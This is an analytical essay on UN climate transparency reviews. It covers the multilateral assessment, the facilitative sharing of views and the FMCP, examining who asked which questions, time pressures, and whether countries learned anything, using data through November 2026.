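The American figure becomes a fall of 21.6% when counted from 2005 with forests and other land included. Both numbers are correct, but the choice between them determines whether the United States looks like a laggard or a success. New Zealand can fairly add that its population grew by half over the period. Governments had no agreed way to adjust for base years, forests, credits and economic upheaval, so they could not say which of these countries had made the greater effort. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Brazil complained in Lima that the countries' different metrics made their efforts impossible to compare.

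The session would also not produce a judgement. In Lima, Brazil and the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries) asked whether the SBI would consider substantive conclusions from the assessment. Yauvoli replied that the conclusions would be procedural.

Governments had no more success with the written reports. The secretariat compiles all the developed countries' reports into one document, which is the natural place to compare them. The SBI discussed the first of these compilations in Lima and reached no conclusions. Ten years later, in Baku, it postponed discussion of the fifth to June 2025. The draft then under discussion, the UNFCCC's *Reporting from and review of Parties included in Annex I* (2025), still offered a choice between taking note of the information and recording that developed countries' total emissions had risen by 4.4% between 2020 and 2021, a figure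 the secretariat had already published.

Comparability was perhaps the wrong goal. Chiew (2014), in *Parties present views at the SBSTA and SBI opening plenary*, reports that the Group of 77 and China had a second reason for wanting the assessment: to build confidence before the Paris negotiations. That aim is more realistic, because governments don't need a common metric to become more confident in one another. It may be enough that each of them attends, explains its figures and takes questions from a rival. By the fifth cycle, the chairs were praising other benefits in their closing remarks in Dubai and Bonn, namely the sharing of experience and the training of national experts. The summaries don't record either chair mentioning comparability.

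It is harder to establish whether the MA built confidence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegates in Lima thought the first day had helped build trust, though some of those answering looked nervous. This was an impression from the corridors on a single day. China's behaviour could be read either way. In Lima it questioned both the EU and the United States, in writing and aloud, but when both faced questions again in December 2023, it asked neither of them anything. It may have been satisfied with what it knew, or it may have stopped expecting much from the answers.

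## What happened when developing countries were questioned?

China also asked questions at the facilitative sharing of views (FSV), the session for developing countries, but gentler ones. In Lima in 2014, it had challenged the European Union over a weak target. At the first FSV, in Bonn in May 2016, it asked Brazil to share its experience of fitting climate goals into sustainable development plans. Brazil replied that this was "beyond the scope of this exercise" but said it welcomed the question because it had argued since 1992 that climate change is a development issue.

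The exchange appears in *Performing accountability*, the main empirical study of the FSV. It covers the first four sessions, two in 2016 and two in 2017, at which 35 developing countries presented their biennial update reports. At least one of its researchers attended each session. The researchers later transcribed the questions and answers from the UNFCCC's recordings and used text-analysis software to label each question by who asked it, who had to answer it and what it was about. They chose three main topics in advance and drew finer categories from the transcripts. The main topics were reporting systems (how a country counts its emissions and tracks its policies), mitigation (what it does to cut emissions) and support (the money, technology and training it needs or gets from abroad).

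The researchers counted the questions, but read the answers and judged them as a whole. They left out the presentations, although some countries used theirs to reply to written questions. The study is therefore reliable on what governments asked aloud, but less so on how well the others replied.

### Who asked

Besides the EU, 34 countries asked questions, 12 of them developing countries by the study's count. Its appendix lists 15 non-Annex I Parties among the questioners. The two figures match if the researchers left out Chile, Mexico and South Korea, which belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The EU, the United States and New Zealand asked the most questions. Among developing countries, China asked the most, followed by India and Brazil. Only the EU, Japan, New Zealand, the United States and China asked questions in all four sessions, and China did not present a report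 of its own at any of them.

In Lima, developing countries had asked most of the questions put to developed ones. Here developed countries asked most of the questions, so each side was mainly interested in the other's reports. Sudan and South Africa were the only African countries to ask a question, and Sudan was the only one of the least developed countries to do so. Of the 35 countries that presented, only 11 appear in the study's list of questioners. The other 24, including Ghana, Namibia, Vietnam and Costa Rica, answered questions but asked none, unless they were among the few speakers the researchers could not identify. The developing countries that did ask questions often questioned another country in their region, as Chile did with Mexico and Malaysia with Vietnam.

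### What they asked about

Most questions were about reporting systems, above all emissions inventories and the government offices that compile them. Many were about which edition of the inventory guidelines a country followed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published a fuller edition in 2006, but the rules for developing countries still referred to the 1996 one. The EU asked India, which was using both, whether having two sets gave it useful flexibility or was a burden. India described how it had applied the 2006 guidelines, the quality of its data and its plans for improvement but, according to the study's summary, did not say which it was.

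Other answers were franker. Turkey asked Serbia what was hardest about setting up a complete reporting system. Serbia said the hardest part was domestic monitoring and reporting, because the ministries concerned did not understand that they had to do it. The United Kingdom asked Colombia how other countries should identify the skills they lacked. Colombia said that its public and private sectors had very different ideas of which skills were missing.

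Governments asked less about mitigation, and their questions on it were mostly about how existing policies worked or what lessons others could draw from them. Japan often asked countries to name their most important measure. Governments more rarely asked how a country had arrived at its policies. New Zealand asked Israel how it had decided each sector's share of its emission cuts, and Israel described a consultation with the groups affected.

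Only a handful of questions dealt with support, which surprised the researchers because support matters so much to developing countries. They suggest that governments neglected it partly because reporting on it was voluntary. The presentations may also have already covered it. The best exchange on support concerned Thailand, which had promised to cut emissions by 7% by 2020 on its own and by up to 20% with foreign help. South Korea asked where in the energy sector Thailand most wanted that help, and India asked why the amount was hard to calculate. Thailand replied that savings from energy efficiency are complicated to measure, which makes it hard to estimate the support needed to achieve them. This reply made the researchers worry that countries may pass over suitable measures in favour of ones that are easier to quantify.

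Almost nobody asked whether a country was doing enough. The FSV's mandate excluded discussion of whether domestic policies were appropriate, and governments respected that. In a 2016 submission to the UNFCCC, India had said it feared that transparency rules would place "de facto limitations" on a developing country's freedom to decide its own pledge. Repeated questions about ambition would have confirmed that fear. Inventories were a safer topic, which governments that had fought over verification for a decade could discuss without reopening the dispute.

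Diplomats chose their subjects for political reasons, and their skill at asking questions had little to do with it. In Lima, China and Brazil had pressed developed countries on their targets, but at the FSV, Brazil asked how India had made "very impressive advances in such short time".

### Twenty minutes and no second question

Each country had about 35 minutes, with 15 for its presentation and 20 for questions. In almost every session, the chair collected questions from several governments before the presenter answered them together. A few presenters then asked whether they had answered satisfactorily, which would have let the questioner follow up, but the chair was short of time and moved on.

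In a 2020 publication, the UNFCCC secretariat calculated that countries received an average of 17 written and oral questions each over the eight sessions up to December 2019. If half of these were asked aloud in the sessions, there was a little over two minutes for each question and its answer. One chapter of the publication is titled "Institutionalizing interactive dialogues", but *Performing accountability* found that the sessions left almost no room for dialogue.

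Grouping the questions saves time, but it also makes them easy to evade. A presenter facing five questions can answer the three comfortable ones at length, and the governments that asked the other two have no chance to object. Misunderstandings also go uncorrected. If India missed the EU's point about the two sets of guidelines, the EU could not ask again.

South Africa presented its report in the first FSV session and criticised the process in March 2017, after the second. In a submission to the UNFCCC that *Performing accountability* cites, it objected to the lack of dialogue and the absence of recommendations on what a country should do next. It also objected that the FSV ran in parallel with the climate negotiations, which kept smaller developing-country delegations from participating fully. A government with three people at the conference will probably send them to the talks that affect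 its interests rather than the FSV. That may be why so few African and island states asked questions, though the researchers did not establish the reason. The sessions were also held in English without interpretation, which probably made it harder for some delegations to take part.

The cautious rules existed to protect developing countries like South Africa from intrusion, but in this criticism South Africa was asking for advice that the rules did not provide. The UN's human rights review, which the study uses as a parallel, lets governments make recommendations to the country under review, although it too forbids follow-up questions.

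### Naming and praising

Governments usually praised a country before questioning it. The researchers call this "naming and praising", a play on human rights campaigners' "naming and shaming". The United States, which had demanded outside verification in Copenhagen, commended Bosnia and Herzegovina for "identifying clear capacity constraints". Germany congratulated Ghana on building a national reporting system. China called India's solar programme a good example to the world, and Malaysia was praised for going "above and beyond" on climate ambition.

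The researchers think the sessions were polite for reasons beyond diplomats' usual manners. Developed countries had wanted this scrutiny for years and needed it to look worthwhile, because governments were then negotiating the rules for its successor under the Paris Agreement. Developing countries wanted recognition for climate efforts that they regarded as voluntary. Tomasz Chruszczow of Poland, who chaired the first session, told its 13 participants that they had made the workshop "historical".

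Questioners also had a practical reason to be gentle. A country that sent no report faced no questions, and many sent none. At the Marrakech conference in November 2016, developed countries were disappointed at how few developing countries had submitted reports, according to TWN, the news service of the Third World Network. According to UNFCCC figures, 31 of the 76 developing countries due to send their first report by December 2014 still had not done so by May 2020. Another 78, all least developed countries or small island states, could report when they chose, and 12 had reported by then.

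The United States and the EU were sensible to thank Mauritania for setting an example to other poor countries, since they had no penalty to threaten and could at least make the questioning pleasant. But every compliment used up part of the 20 minutes, and a country with a poor record could expect much the same warmth as one with a good record.

### Did anyone learn anything?

*Performing accountability* warns that short sessions, one-off questions and the lack of recommended follow-up could turn the FSV into an empty ritual. But it concludes that the first four sessions were more than an empty ritual, because they helped countries learn about reporting and, to a lesser extent, about one another's climate policies. It calls the result a deliberately limited form of answerability and adds that this may help build trust, though the study did not measure trust.

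There is fairly good evidence that the sessions were more than ritual. The researchers judged the answers generally comprehensive and technically detailed, and several contained unforced admissions. One government volunteered that its own ministries did not know they were supposed to report, which it would be unlikely to do if it were only performing for an audience. Argentina admitted that it could not easily separate climate finance from other money coming into the country, and other governments recognised the difficulty. Such admissions could show officials with the same problem that not everyone else had solved it. Singapore made this point when it thanked Vietnam for being open about its problems, which showed other developing countries that "we're not alone".

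That is reassurance, though, and learning is a stronger claim. To show that someone learned from an answer, one would want to find an official who heard it and then did something differently. The researchers worked from transcripts and did not interview officials or follow them home. In places they write more cautiously of the "potential" for learning, and they call for fieldwork to find out what the sessions did inside countries. (Later studies have looked for effects on policy.)

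The pattern of questions also doesn't fit the learning explanation well. The keenest questioners were the EU, the United States and New Zealand, which had compiled detailed inventories for many years and needed little advice on how to start. The UK's request that Colombia advise "other countries" seems meant to help those countries rather than the UK. The countries with the most to gain mostly kept quiet. They may have learned by listening, but only if they attended, and South Africa complained that many could not.

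Serbia offers the best direct testimony. When Austria asked it for another benefit of the whole process of reports, expert analysis and questions, Serbia said it was easier to learn from others' experience, especially from neighbours doing similar things at different stages. But this benefit seems to come from regional cooperation over months or years, and at most in small part from the 20 minutes in Bonn.

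Reports did get better. Namibia, which presented at the first FSV, covered mitigation only in energy and waste in its first report, according to the UNFCCC. Its second added industry, farming and forests, and by its third it had a consistent series of emissions figures over time. Three quarters of the 57 developing countries that had reported by May 2020 used the 2006 guidelines in their latest report, although the rules did not require it. Governments had repeatedly asked about those guidelines at the FSV and praised countries for adopting them, so the sessions plausibly had some influence.

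But experts had already gone through each report with the country's own officials before the FSV. *First experiences with the first round of International Consultation and Analysis* (Lichte, 2017), which drew on a German-backed project that helped eight countries with their reports, credits this expert stage with a better understanding of the reporting rules and with ideas for continuous improvement. It lists no separate benefit from the FSV. The secretariat attributes the improvements to the expert analysis, the FSV and the countries' own efforts, without separating their effects. Of the three, the FSV is the least likely to explain Namibia's better reporting on its farms and forests, because it consisted of 20 minutes of mostly friendly questions.

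The researchers' evidence supports about half of their conclusion. It shows that governments exchanged real information, some of it unflattering, which a ritual would not have needed. The researchers only infer that anyone used the information.

### What campaigners would have asked

According to the study, campaign groups paid little attention to the FSV, although they could sit in the room. One exception was ECO's *Facilitating the Sharing of Your Views* (2019), published on 19 June, the day of the seventh session. It printed questions for all nine countries about to present and explained that observers could not ask questions themselves.

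Campaigners were not much tougher than diplomats. ECO began by congratulating the nine countries and calling the FSV a "constructive and welcoming environment". Its questions to six of the countries were about reporting, as most of the governments' questions had been. For example, it asked Vietnam what improvements it planned for its next report, and Thailand what it had learned from other countries that struggled with the same data gaps.

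Three of ECO's nine questions went further. ECO noted that South Korea's South Chungcheong province had joined an alliance of governments giving up coal power, and asked whether the country still planned to build new coal plants. It asked South Africa how and when it would update its strategy for emissions to peak, level off and decline, and how that strategy would address a fair transition for those affected. North Macedonia's report had forecast more than 6,200 green jobs by 2035, and ECO asked how the government was involving workers in those industries in its decisions. Only the coal question could have embarrassed a government. At the sessions in the study, by contrast, South Korea had received praise for its emissions trading scheme.

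ECO's nine questions were also better because each started from something specific to the country. Brazil had reported that it would revise its system for monitoring climate policies in 2017, so ECO asked what had come of that. Turkey's question about the biggest challenge of a reporting system would fit any country, which made it easier to answer vaguely than a question about a revision due two years earlier.

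This evidence weakens the idea that letting observers speak would transform these sessions. Campaigners could print whatever they liked in ECO, yet they mostly chose the same subjects as the governments. Their questions showed more preparation, which governments could match if they gave somebody time to read the reports. ECO may have softened its wording in the hope that a diplomat would borrow a question, so campaigners might be blunter if they could speak in the sessions.

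### Since 2017

The UNFCCC lists 20 FSV workshops up to June 2026, so 16 have taken place since the last one in the study. Two of them, in November 2020 and June 2021, were online because of the pandemic. By December 2019 the sessions had covered 61 reports from 41 countries, so 20 came from countries that had already taken part.

Fewer countries have taken part since then. Seven developing countries participated in Glasgow in 2021, according to UN Climate Change News (2021). The last biennial update reports were due by the end of 2024, and since June 2025 the FSV has run alongside its replacement, the FMCP. Only Bhutan, Honduras and the United Arab Emirates presented at the FSV in Belém in November 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation on its sixty-third session*. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation on its sixty-fourth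 session* shows that three countries presented at the FSV in Bonn in June 2026, while 37 Parties went through the FMCP at the same conference. The table gives the figures for eight of the 20 sessions.

| FSV session | Countries answering at the FSV | Parties answering at the FMCP alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 13 | – |
| November 2016 | 7 | – |
| May 2017 | 10 | – |
| November 2017 | 5 | – |
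| June 2019 | 9 | – |
| November 2021 | 7 | – |
| November 2025 | 3 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 37 |

Three developing countries, Ecuador, Niger and Seychelles, took questions in June 2026. Algeria and Micronesia were on an earlier version of the programme, the UNFCCC's *Twentieth workshop of the facilitative sharing of views (FSV)*, but did not present. Niger took questions on a report it had submitted three and a half years earlier, in December 2022. New Zealand and the United Kingdom each sent it one written question. Both also spoke in the room, as did Canada and the EU. No developing country asked Niger a question.

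The UNFCCC's *Record of the facilitative sharing of views at the sixty-fourth session* (2026) lists no question to Niger about the most striking figure in its presentation. The record shows that Niger's emissions more than tripled between 1990 and 2019 without counting land use and forests, and rose by 1,270% when they are included. Niger attributed this mainly to farming, forestry and other land use. A rise that large could reflect the loss of forests and soils or a weakness in the 1990 figure, and the difference matters to anyone relying on the inventory. By contrast, in Lima, China had questioned Cyprus about a much smaller oddity in a chart.

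Governments asked Niger about solar microgrids, the lessons of climate policy on farms, and the benefits of its reporting system. Some of the answers were useful. Niger explained that small farmers lacked finance, technology and advice, and that it was hard to measure the emissions saved by projects that also served other purposes. The most searching question was about how the Kandadji hydropower programme would affect local communities. Niger said it had held continuous consultations and was providing resettlement support and help to restore livelihoods. The record does not give the number of people who had to move.

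Niger (2026) also answered questions from the workshop in writing four days later, so there is a written record as well as a video. Little else has changed since 2017. The four governments commended Niger before asking their questions, and the session again took place in English during a negotiating conference. *Facilitative sharing of views workshop at the sixty-fifth session* (Wang, 2026) allots each country 18 minutes of questions at the next workshop, planned for Antalya in November 2026, and invites each to share its "success stories".

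Ecuador went through both the facilitative sharing of views (FSV) and the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress (FMCP) at the same conference in Bonn. At the FSV, it presented a report from February 2023 with emissions data for 2018, according to the UNFCCC's *Twentieth Workshop on the Facilitative Sharing of Views* (2026), although it had already submitted the first of its new biennial transparency reports.

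## How has the session coped since it was opened to all countries?

The first FMCP, in June 2025, involved only Andorra, Guyana and Panama. Nine Parties, including the European Union and South Africa, answered questions in Belém that November, and 37, including Ecuador, did so in Bonn in June 2026. A fourth group followed in Antalya in November 2026, during the COP31 climate summit.

| | June 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
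|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties answering | 3 | 9 | 37 | About 31 (inferred) |
| Written questions | 47 | 111 | 182 | Record due in December |
| Written questions per Party | 15.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 | – |
| Parties that wrote | 8 | 7 | 7 | – |
| Spoken questions | 21 | 54 | 148 | Record due in December |
| Spoken questions per Party | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Parties that spoke | 15 | 21 | 24 | – |

In Antalya, 31 Parties appear to have taken part in the fourth FMCP session, fewer than the roughly 40 that UN Climate Change had expected in July. This number is inferred from two others. The UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), in its version of 19 November, puts the total so far at 80 Parties, and Gardiner had counted 49 over the first three sessions.

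The official record should settle the matter, and it is due within a month of the session. *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) reports that the SBI closed its Antalya meeting late on 14 November. The UNFCCC's *SBI 65* page, which covers that meeting, still listed no reports on 23 November. The record could take much longer than a month, since the procedural summary for Belém is dated more than four months after the session, though the one for June 2026 took less than three weeks.

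### Fewer questions for each country

Governments asked far more questions as the sessions grew, from 68 in June 2025 to 330 a year later. But the number of Parties answering grew faster, so each faced fewer. Counting written and spoken questions together, the average fell from about 23 per Party in June 2025 to 18 in Belém and 9 in June 2026. Developing countries had received an average of 17 at the older facilitative sharing of views (FSV) up to 2019, so the Belém average was about the same as before and the June 2026 average was about half.

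The first session sets a high baseline for how much attention each country gets. Andorra, with fewer than 100,000 people, received close attention because only two other countries were answering that day. Few diplomats would argue that every country should get 16 written questions.

A shortage of meeting time can't explain the fall in written questions, the steeper of the two falls, because governments submit these questions online months ahead and the rules don't limit how many they send. The number depends on how much work the few governments that write them can do. Eight governments sent about six questions each for June 2025, and seven sent 26 each for June 2026. Each of the seven would have had to write 83 in a month to give all 37 Parties as many as Andorra, Guyana and Panama had received on average. A longer meeting wouldn't change this, but a few more governments willing to write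 questions would help a great deal.

The UNFCCC's page for June 2026 lists no written questions for Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania or Uruguay, so the other 33 Parties averaged 5.5 each. All four are small emitters, and a government that can write only a limited number of questions could reasonably direct them to other Parties. Each of the four did get questions at the meeting and later posted written answers to them.

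### Where the time went

The secretariat anticipated that time would be a problem. Two days after the first session, it showed delegates how the two hours had been used (UN Climate Change, *Reflection session on FMCP*, 2025). Questions and answers took 54 minutes, recorded presentations 29 and opening statements 13. The other 24 minutes were spent on procedure and on opening and closing the meeting. Excluding those 24 minutes, the session took an average of 32 minutes per Party.

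The secretariat warned that, at that rate, 25 Parties would need two and a half days of negotiating time and 40 would need four. Delegates had liked the format, according to a survey that 51 Parties and six observers answered, but it could not handle the number of Parties expected. The slides ended with the question of how to fit 25 or more Parties into a single session.

In June 2026, the 37 Parties shared four three-hour blocks, or just over 19 minutes each. Most of the time saved per Party came from moving the recorded presentations out of the meeting. They had taken nearly ten minutes per Party at the first session, and delegates could now watch them online beforehand.

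The five-minute limit on statements protected the discussion better than the drop from 32 minutes to 19 suggests. If each Party used its full five minutes, about 14 remained for questions and answers, minus the time for opening and closing. That compares with 18 minutes at the first FMCP, an average of 16 for developed countries in the multilateral assessment (MA) in Bonn in 2024, and about 20 for developing countries at the early FSV sessions.

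The chairs still ran out of time. According to the UNFCCC, 42 of the 148 questions from the floor got no answer in the room. Those 42 were addressed to 22 Parties. The other 106 were answered, an average of fewer than three for each Party in the session. The summaries for the first two sessions mention no unanswered questions.

Fourteen minutes for three answered questions is almost five minutes each, about twice as long as at the first session. Some of that time went on asking the 42 questions that nobody had time to answer. Statements may also have overrun, or ministers and senior officials may talk for longer than technical staff. If so, firmer chairing would leave time to answer more questions without adding an hour to the timetable.

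Whether a Party had time to reply depended heavily on its place in the programme. The secretariat divided the 37 Parties into eight sets, and the 21 that have since posted written answers to leftover questions came from only five of those sets. They include every Party in the set made up of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom, but none of the nine that spoke on the first morning, among them Australia, Brazil and Germany. One afternoon set had six Parties instead of the planned four or five, which cut the average time to 15 minutes each.

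China shared a 90-minute session with Bhutan, the Maldives and Uzbekistan, and all four posted answers afterwards. Governments that wanted to ask about Chinese coal had to compete for time with questions to three much smaller emitters. Equal time is a poor way to divide attention if the aim is to learn whether the world is cutting its emissions. But it is the natural rule among sovereign states, and any proposal to give large emitters more time would probably reopen the old dispute over who deserves scrutiny.

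Counting late answers, 21 of the 22 Parties had replied. When an answer comes late, the questioner loses the chance to respond, because nobody reconvenes the meeting to discuss the written replies.

### Recordings, groups and five-minute conversations

Gardiner told governments in July that the June arrangements had worked effectively. All 37 Parties did get their turn, but her assessment is generous, because the session left more than a quarter of its spoken questions for later.

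Recording the presentations has been the most successful change. A country can explain itself at any length, with subtitles, and the public can watch without following a technical meeting. For Antalya, the organisers also planned to screen the recordings at a central spot in the venue. However, the delegates who most need the background have to find time to watch while negotiating other things at the same conference. Thirty-seven ten-minute videos would take more than six hours.

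Even rich countries face that competition for people. Ursula Fuentes Hutfilter delivered Germany's statement at the FMCP on 10 June. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's list of that day's meetings also includes talks on a programme for cutting emissions faster, which she and another official were running. The problem is worse for small delegations, a complaint South Africa had made about the FSV.

The FMCP has discussed several countries together since the first session, which cuts down on procedure. But this brings back the FSV's problem of grouped questions, and with five countries answering in one discussion, a questioner who presses one country on a point takes time from the other four.

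The secretariat tried to make up for this with informal dialogues after the formal meeting. In June 2025 it used a "world café" format, in which about 60 delegates split into three groups, one for each of the three Parties, and talked in three 20-minute rounds. C2ES's *Harnessing the FMCP* (2025) reports that delegates received the format well, and suggests that later dialogues could split by theme, such as cutting emissions and adapting to climate change.

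By June 2026 the dialogues had shrunk as well, to 14 rounds of five minutes each, held in the lunch breaks on 12 and 13 June. Five minutes is too short to pursue an argument through a second and third question. Delegates can still use the time to meet the person who runs another country's emissions inventory and arrange to write to them, which may be more useful to an official than anything said on the podium.

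The dialogues also do little to make governments answerable. They are voluntary and informal, and Gardiner's letter directs readers to the UNFCCC's account on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for "reflections" on the June 2026 round. Officials may well be more candid in these conditions, but they don't give their answers in public, so nobody can hold their countries to them later.

Small island states and least developed countries have the right to appear as a group, which would save time. By June 2026 none had done so, perhaps because a group slot gives each country little chance to show what it has done.

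### Who has answered, and who hasn't

About half of the 49 Parties in the first three sessions were developing countries. C2ES's *Turning Global Climate Commitments into Implementation* (2026) reports that the 37 Parties in the June 2026 session account for half of global emissions. They included China, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia. The EU had already answered questions in Belém.

Poorer countries were much less common. Only five of the 49 were African: Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa. None of the 49 was on the UN's list of least developed countries, which Bhutan had left in 2023.

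India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, all large emitters, also did not answer questions at any of the first three sessions. India asked other Parties questions at two of them and Saudi Arabia at all three. South Korea asked questions both in writing and aloud every time. Not having taken a turn doesn't prove that a Party was reluctant, because its place in the queue depends on when it submitted its biennial transparency report (BTR) and when the experts finished their review. The Antalya record will show whether any of the four answered questions there.

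The United States neither asked nor answered questions at the first three sessions. It was still a Party to the Paris Agreement during the two sessions of 2025, but its turn to answer may not have come by then. Since leaving the agreement in January 2026, it has not been required to take part. The FMCP has therefore lost one of the largest emitters, which was also one of the governments that asked the most questions at the FSV.

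For the full membership, the best figures are in the unadopted Antalya draft. It counts 140 first reports, 112 completed expert reviews and 80 Parties in the FMCP. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives the Paris Agreement 195 Parties, a figure that may still include the United States. On these numbers:

| Stage reached by November 2026 | Parties | Share of 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a first BTR | 140 | 72% |
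| Experts completed the review | 112 | 57% |
| Took part in the FMCP | 80 | 41% |

The draft decision failed, but probably for reasons unrelated to its statistics. Stiell (2026), who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, confirms in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that governments reached no consensus on the decision, which its backers called the Antalya Pact. He calls the transparency framework the "backbone" of the evidence on countries' progress, but gives no counts of his own. The draft's figures are provisional but plausible, since they are consistent with the 49 Parties already on record and with a somewhat smaller session in Antalya.

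About 55 Parties had not submitted a report almost two years after the deadline. Many of them are probably least developed countries or small island states, which are allowed to report when they choose.

The rule that even a Party without a report must face questions took effect at the end of 2025, but there's no sign that the secretariat acted on it at the next session, in June 2026. UN Climate Change describes all 37 countries at that session as presenting their first BTRs, so none of them can have been there for failing to submit one. With 37 willing Parties and too little time for their answers, the secretariat had little reason to chase unwilling ones. The Antalya draft would only have encouraged latecomers to report as soon as possible. For now, a government can avoid questions by not submitting a report, as it could under the FSV.

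### Is the bigger session a success?

The number of countries taking part rose from 3 to 9 to 37 mainly because experts had finished reviewing the reports that arrived around the end of 2024. UN Climate Change presents the record turnout of June 2026 as growing momentum, but the increase is weak evidence of that because taking part is compulsory and the secretariat schedules countries as their reviews finish.

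Attendance is still meaningful because countries face no penalty for staying away. So is the number of reports, with 140 Parties producing a BTR in under two years, a much quicker start than developing countries made with their update reports. Some governments also sent more senior people. C2ES had urged the four countries hosting or presiding over recent summits to send ministers or other high-level speakers, and two of them, Australia and Brazil, sent the most prominent figures available.

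C2ES, a think tank, warned in 2025 of the opposite danger, that shortening the FMCP unnecessarily could undermine its purpose. It argued that a session lasting many hours or even days should be seen as an opportunity, and proposed scheduling it so that as many delegations as possible can attend, as summits do for speeches by national leaders. In Belém, only 46 Parties took part in any capacity, according to the UNFCCC.

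Countries now receive fewer questions each, but this probably matters less than the size of the fall suggests. Countries in Belém received 18 questions each, twice as many as in June 2026, but C2ES reports that some of them had invited difficult questions and felt that nobody asked any. Receiving half as many easy questions is not a great loss. A session at which China explained its coal policy, even briefly, is also clearly preferable to the first session, at which 15 governments questioned three small countries.

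The wider session was therefore better on balance than the older ones. What it lost was mostly follow-up, which had been weak in the older sessions too, and written questions, which governments could restore if more than seven of them submitted any.

### The next reports are almost due

The second BTRs are due on 31 December 2026. If the Antalya draft is right, 60 Parties that submitted a first report will have to submit their second before anyone has questioned them on the first. Experts had finished reviewing 32 of those first reports but not the other 28.

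The delay means that sessions discuss outdated reports. A Party that reported on time and answered questions in Antalya was explaining a document almost two years old, about six weeks before the next one was due. New Zealand's abandoned plan to price farm emissions shows how much a government's policy can change in less time.

More Parties also need turns than the planners assumed. C2ES cites a secretariat estimate that 20 to 30 Parties per session would be enough to complete each two-year cycle. The four sessions in a cycle would then cover 80 to 120 Parties, but 140 have already reported. Giving each of them one turn in 2027 and 2028 would take 35 Parties per session, roughly as many as in the June 2026 session, which overran. Adding separate turns for the 60 left over from the first round would raise that to 50 per session, which would take more than 16 hours at the June 2026 pace.

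The secretariat could avoid this by having the 60 countries answer questions on both reports at once. That might improve the questions, since a government could ask why a promise in the first report was missing from the second. But the questions on both reports would have to fit into the same 15 minutes.

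## Do spoken questions add anything to written ones?

If written questions served the same purpose as spoken ones, governments could keep the web portal and drop the meeting, so the shortage of meeting time would matter less. The FMCP allows a reasonable test of this because almost every Party gets both kinds of question about the same report within a few months. Differences between the written and spoken questions therefore can't come from differences between the countries answering them. They can still come from differences between the countries asking, because most governments that ask questions in the meeting don't submit written ones.

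### Who asks

Seven Parties, all wealthy, sent written questions for June 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UNFCCC lists 24 Parties that spoke, including all seven of these as well as Belize, the Cook Islands, Gambia, Malawi and Samoa. The 2025 sessions were similar. According to the UNFCCC, eight Parties wrote and 15 spoke in June 2025, and seven wrote and 21 spoke in Belém that November. The table counts non-Annex I Parties other than South Korea as developing countries.

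| | June 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that wrote | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Parties that spoke | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| Parties that spoke but did not write | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| Developing countries that wrote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developing countries that spoke | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Over the three sessions, nine Parties submitted written questions and 35 asked questions aloud. The 26 that have asked only spoken questions include China, India, Brazil and South Africa. They also include Nepal, Gambia and Malawi, all least developed countries when they spoke. No country in that group had answered questions by June 2026, so asking questions aloud was its only part in the formal exchange.

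The reason is probably that written questions take more work. Guyana's report is more than 360 pages long, and a government that wants to submit a written question has to find something in it to ask about two months before the meeting. To ask a question aloud, the government needs one delegate who is already in Bonn and has listened to a five-minute statement.

The count of 17 extra speakers in June 2026 overstates the gain, though, because seven are EU member states and the EU had already submitted written questions on their behalf. Czechia, for example, asked Canada about its progress on stricter methane rules for its oil and gas industry. In UNFCCC's *Written responses by Canada* (2026), Canada noted that the EU had sent the same question through the portal, and repeated its answer. Without the EU members, the meeting still added ten new questioners, nine of them developing countries,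 which more than doubled the number of independent questioners. The four small emitters that had received no written questions were also asked questions at the meeting.

### What they ask

After the first session, UN Climate Change classed 8 of the 47 written questions (17%) and 8 of the 21 spoken ones (38%) as being about policy. It classed the rest as technical, on matters such as data gaps, methods and the use of flexibility.

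These numbers are very small and come from a session in which three countries answered questions. If the secretariat had put three of the spoken policy questions in the other category, policy questions would have made up 24% of the spoken round. The two rounds had the same number of policy questions, and the written share is lower only because the written round had many more technical questions.

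The secretariat's figure for written policy questions looks too low. It did not publish how it sorted the questions, but on a plain reading about 14 of the 47, or 30%, are about policy. For example, the United Kingdom asked Andorra about its rules for new homes that use almost no energy, and Canada asked Panama how it had drawn up its list of green investments. The secretariat's definition of policy also covers institutional arrangements, which would add several more. Most of the gap between written and spoken questions could therefore come from the sorting, unless the secretariat was just as strict with the spoken ones.

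A policy question isn't necessarily difficult either, so reading the questions themselves is a better guide. The table sorts all 43 written questions that governments sent to China, Norway and Guyana. China is the largest emitter, Norway is a rich exporter of oil and gas, and Guyana is a developing country whose oil production is growing fast. A question counts as searching if it points to a gap or conflict between a country's goals and its situation and asks the government about it. Another reader might classify two or three of them differently.

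| Party | Written questions | Data, methods and reporting | Routine policy | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (2026) | 19 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Norway (2026) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Guyana (2025) | 16 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 32 | 7 | 4 |

In a typical routine question, Canada asked Guyana for examples of good practice in checking an emissions inventory. The same question appears word for word in the UNFCCC's compilations for Panama and Andorra. Some of Canada's policy questions are standard too. It asked Panama in 2025 and Norway in 2026 how Indigenous perspectives had shaped their climate plans. Officials who compile inventories may learn something from the answers, but the questions will not worry any government.

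In a harder question, South Korea noted that China wanted about 25% of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by 2030 but had reached only 17.9% in 2023, and asked how China would speed up. The UNFCCC published China's reply, which usefully gave a newer figure of 21.7% for 2025 and added that renewable generation had grown slightly more than electricity demand that year. On those numbers, the target looks well within reach. But South Korea had also pointed out that fossil fuels still made up 81.8% of the energy mix, and the reply did not mention coal.

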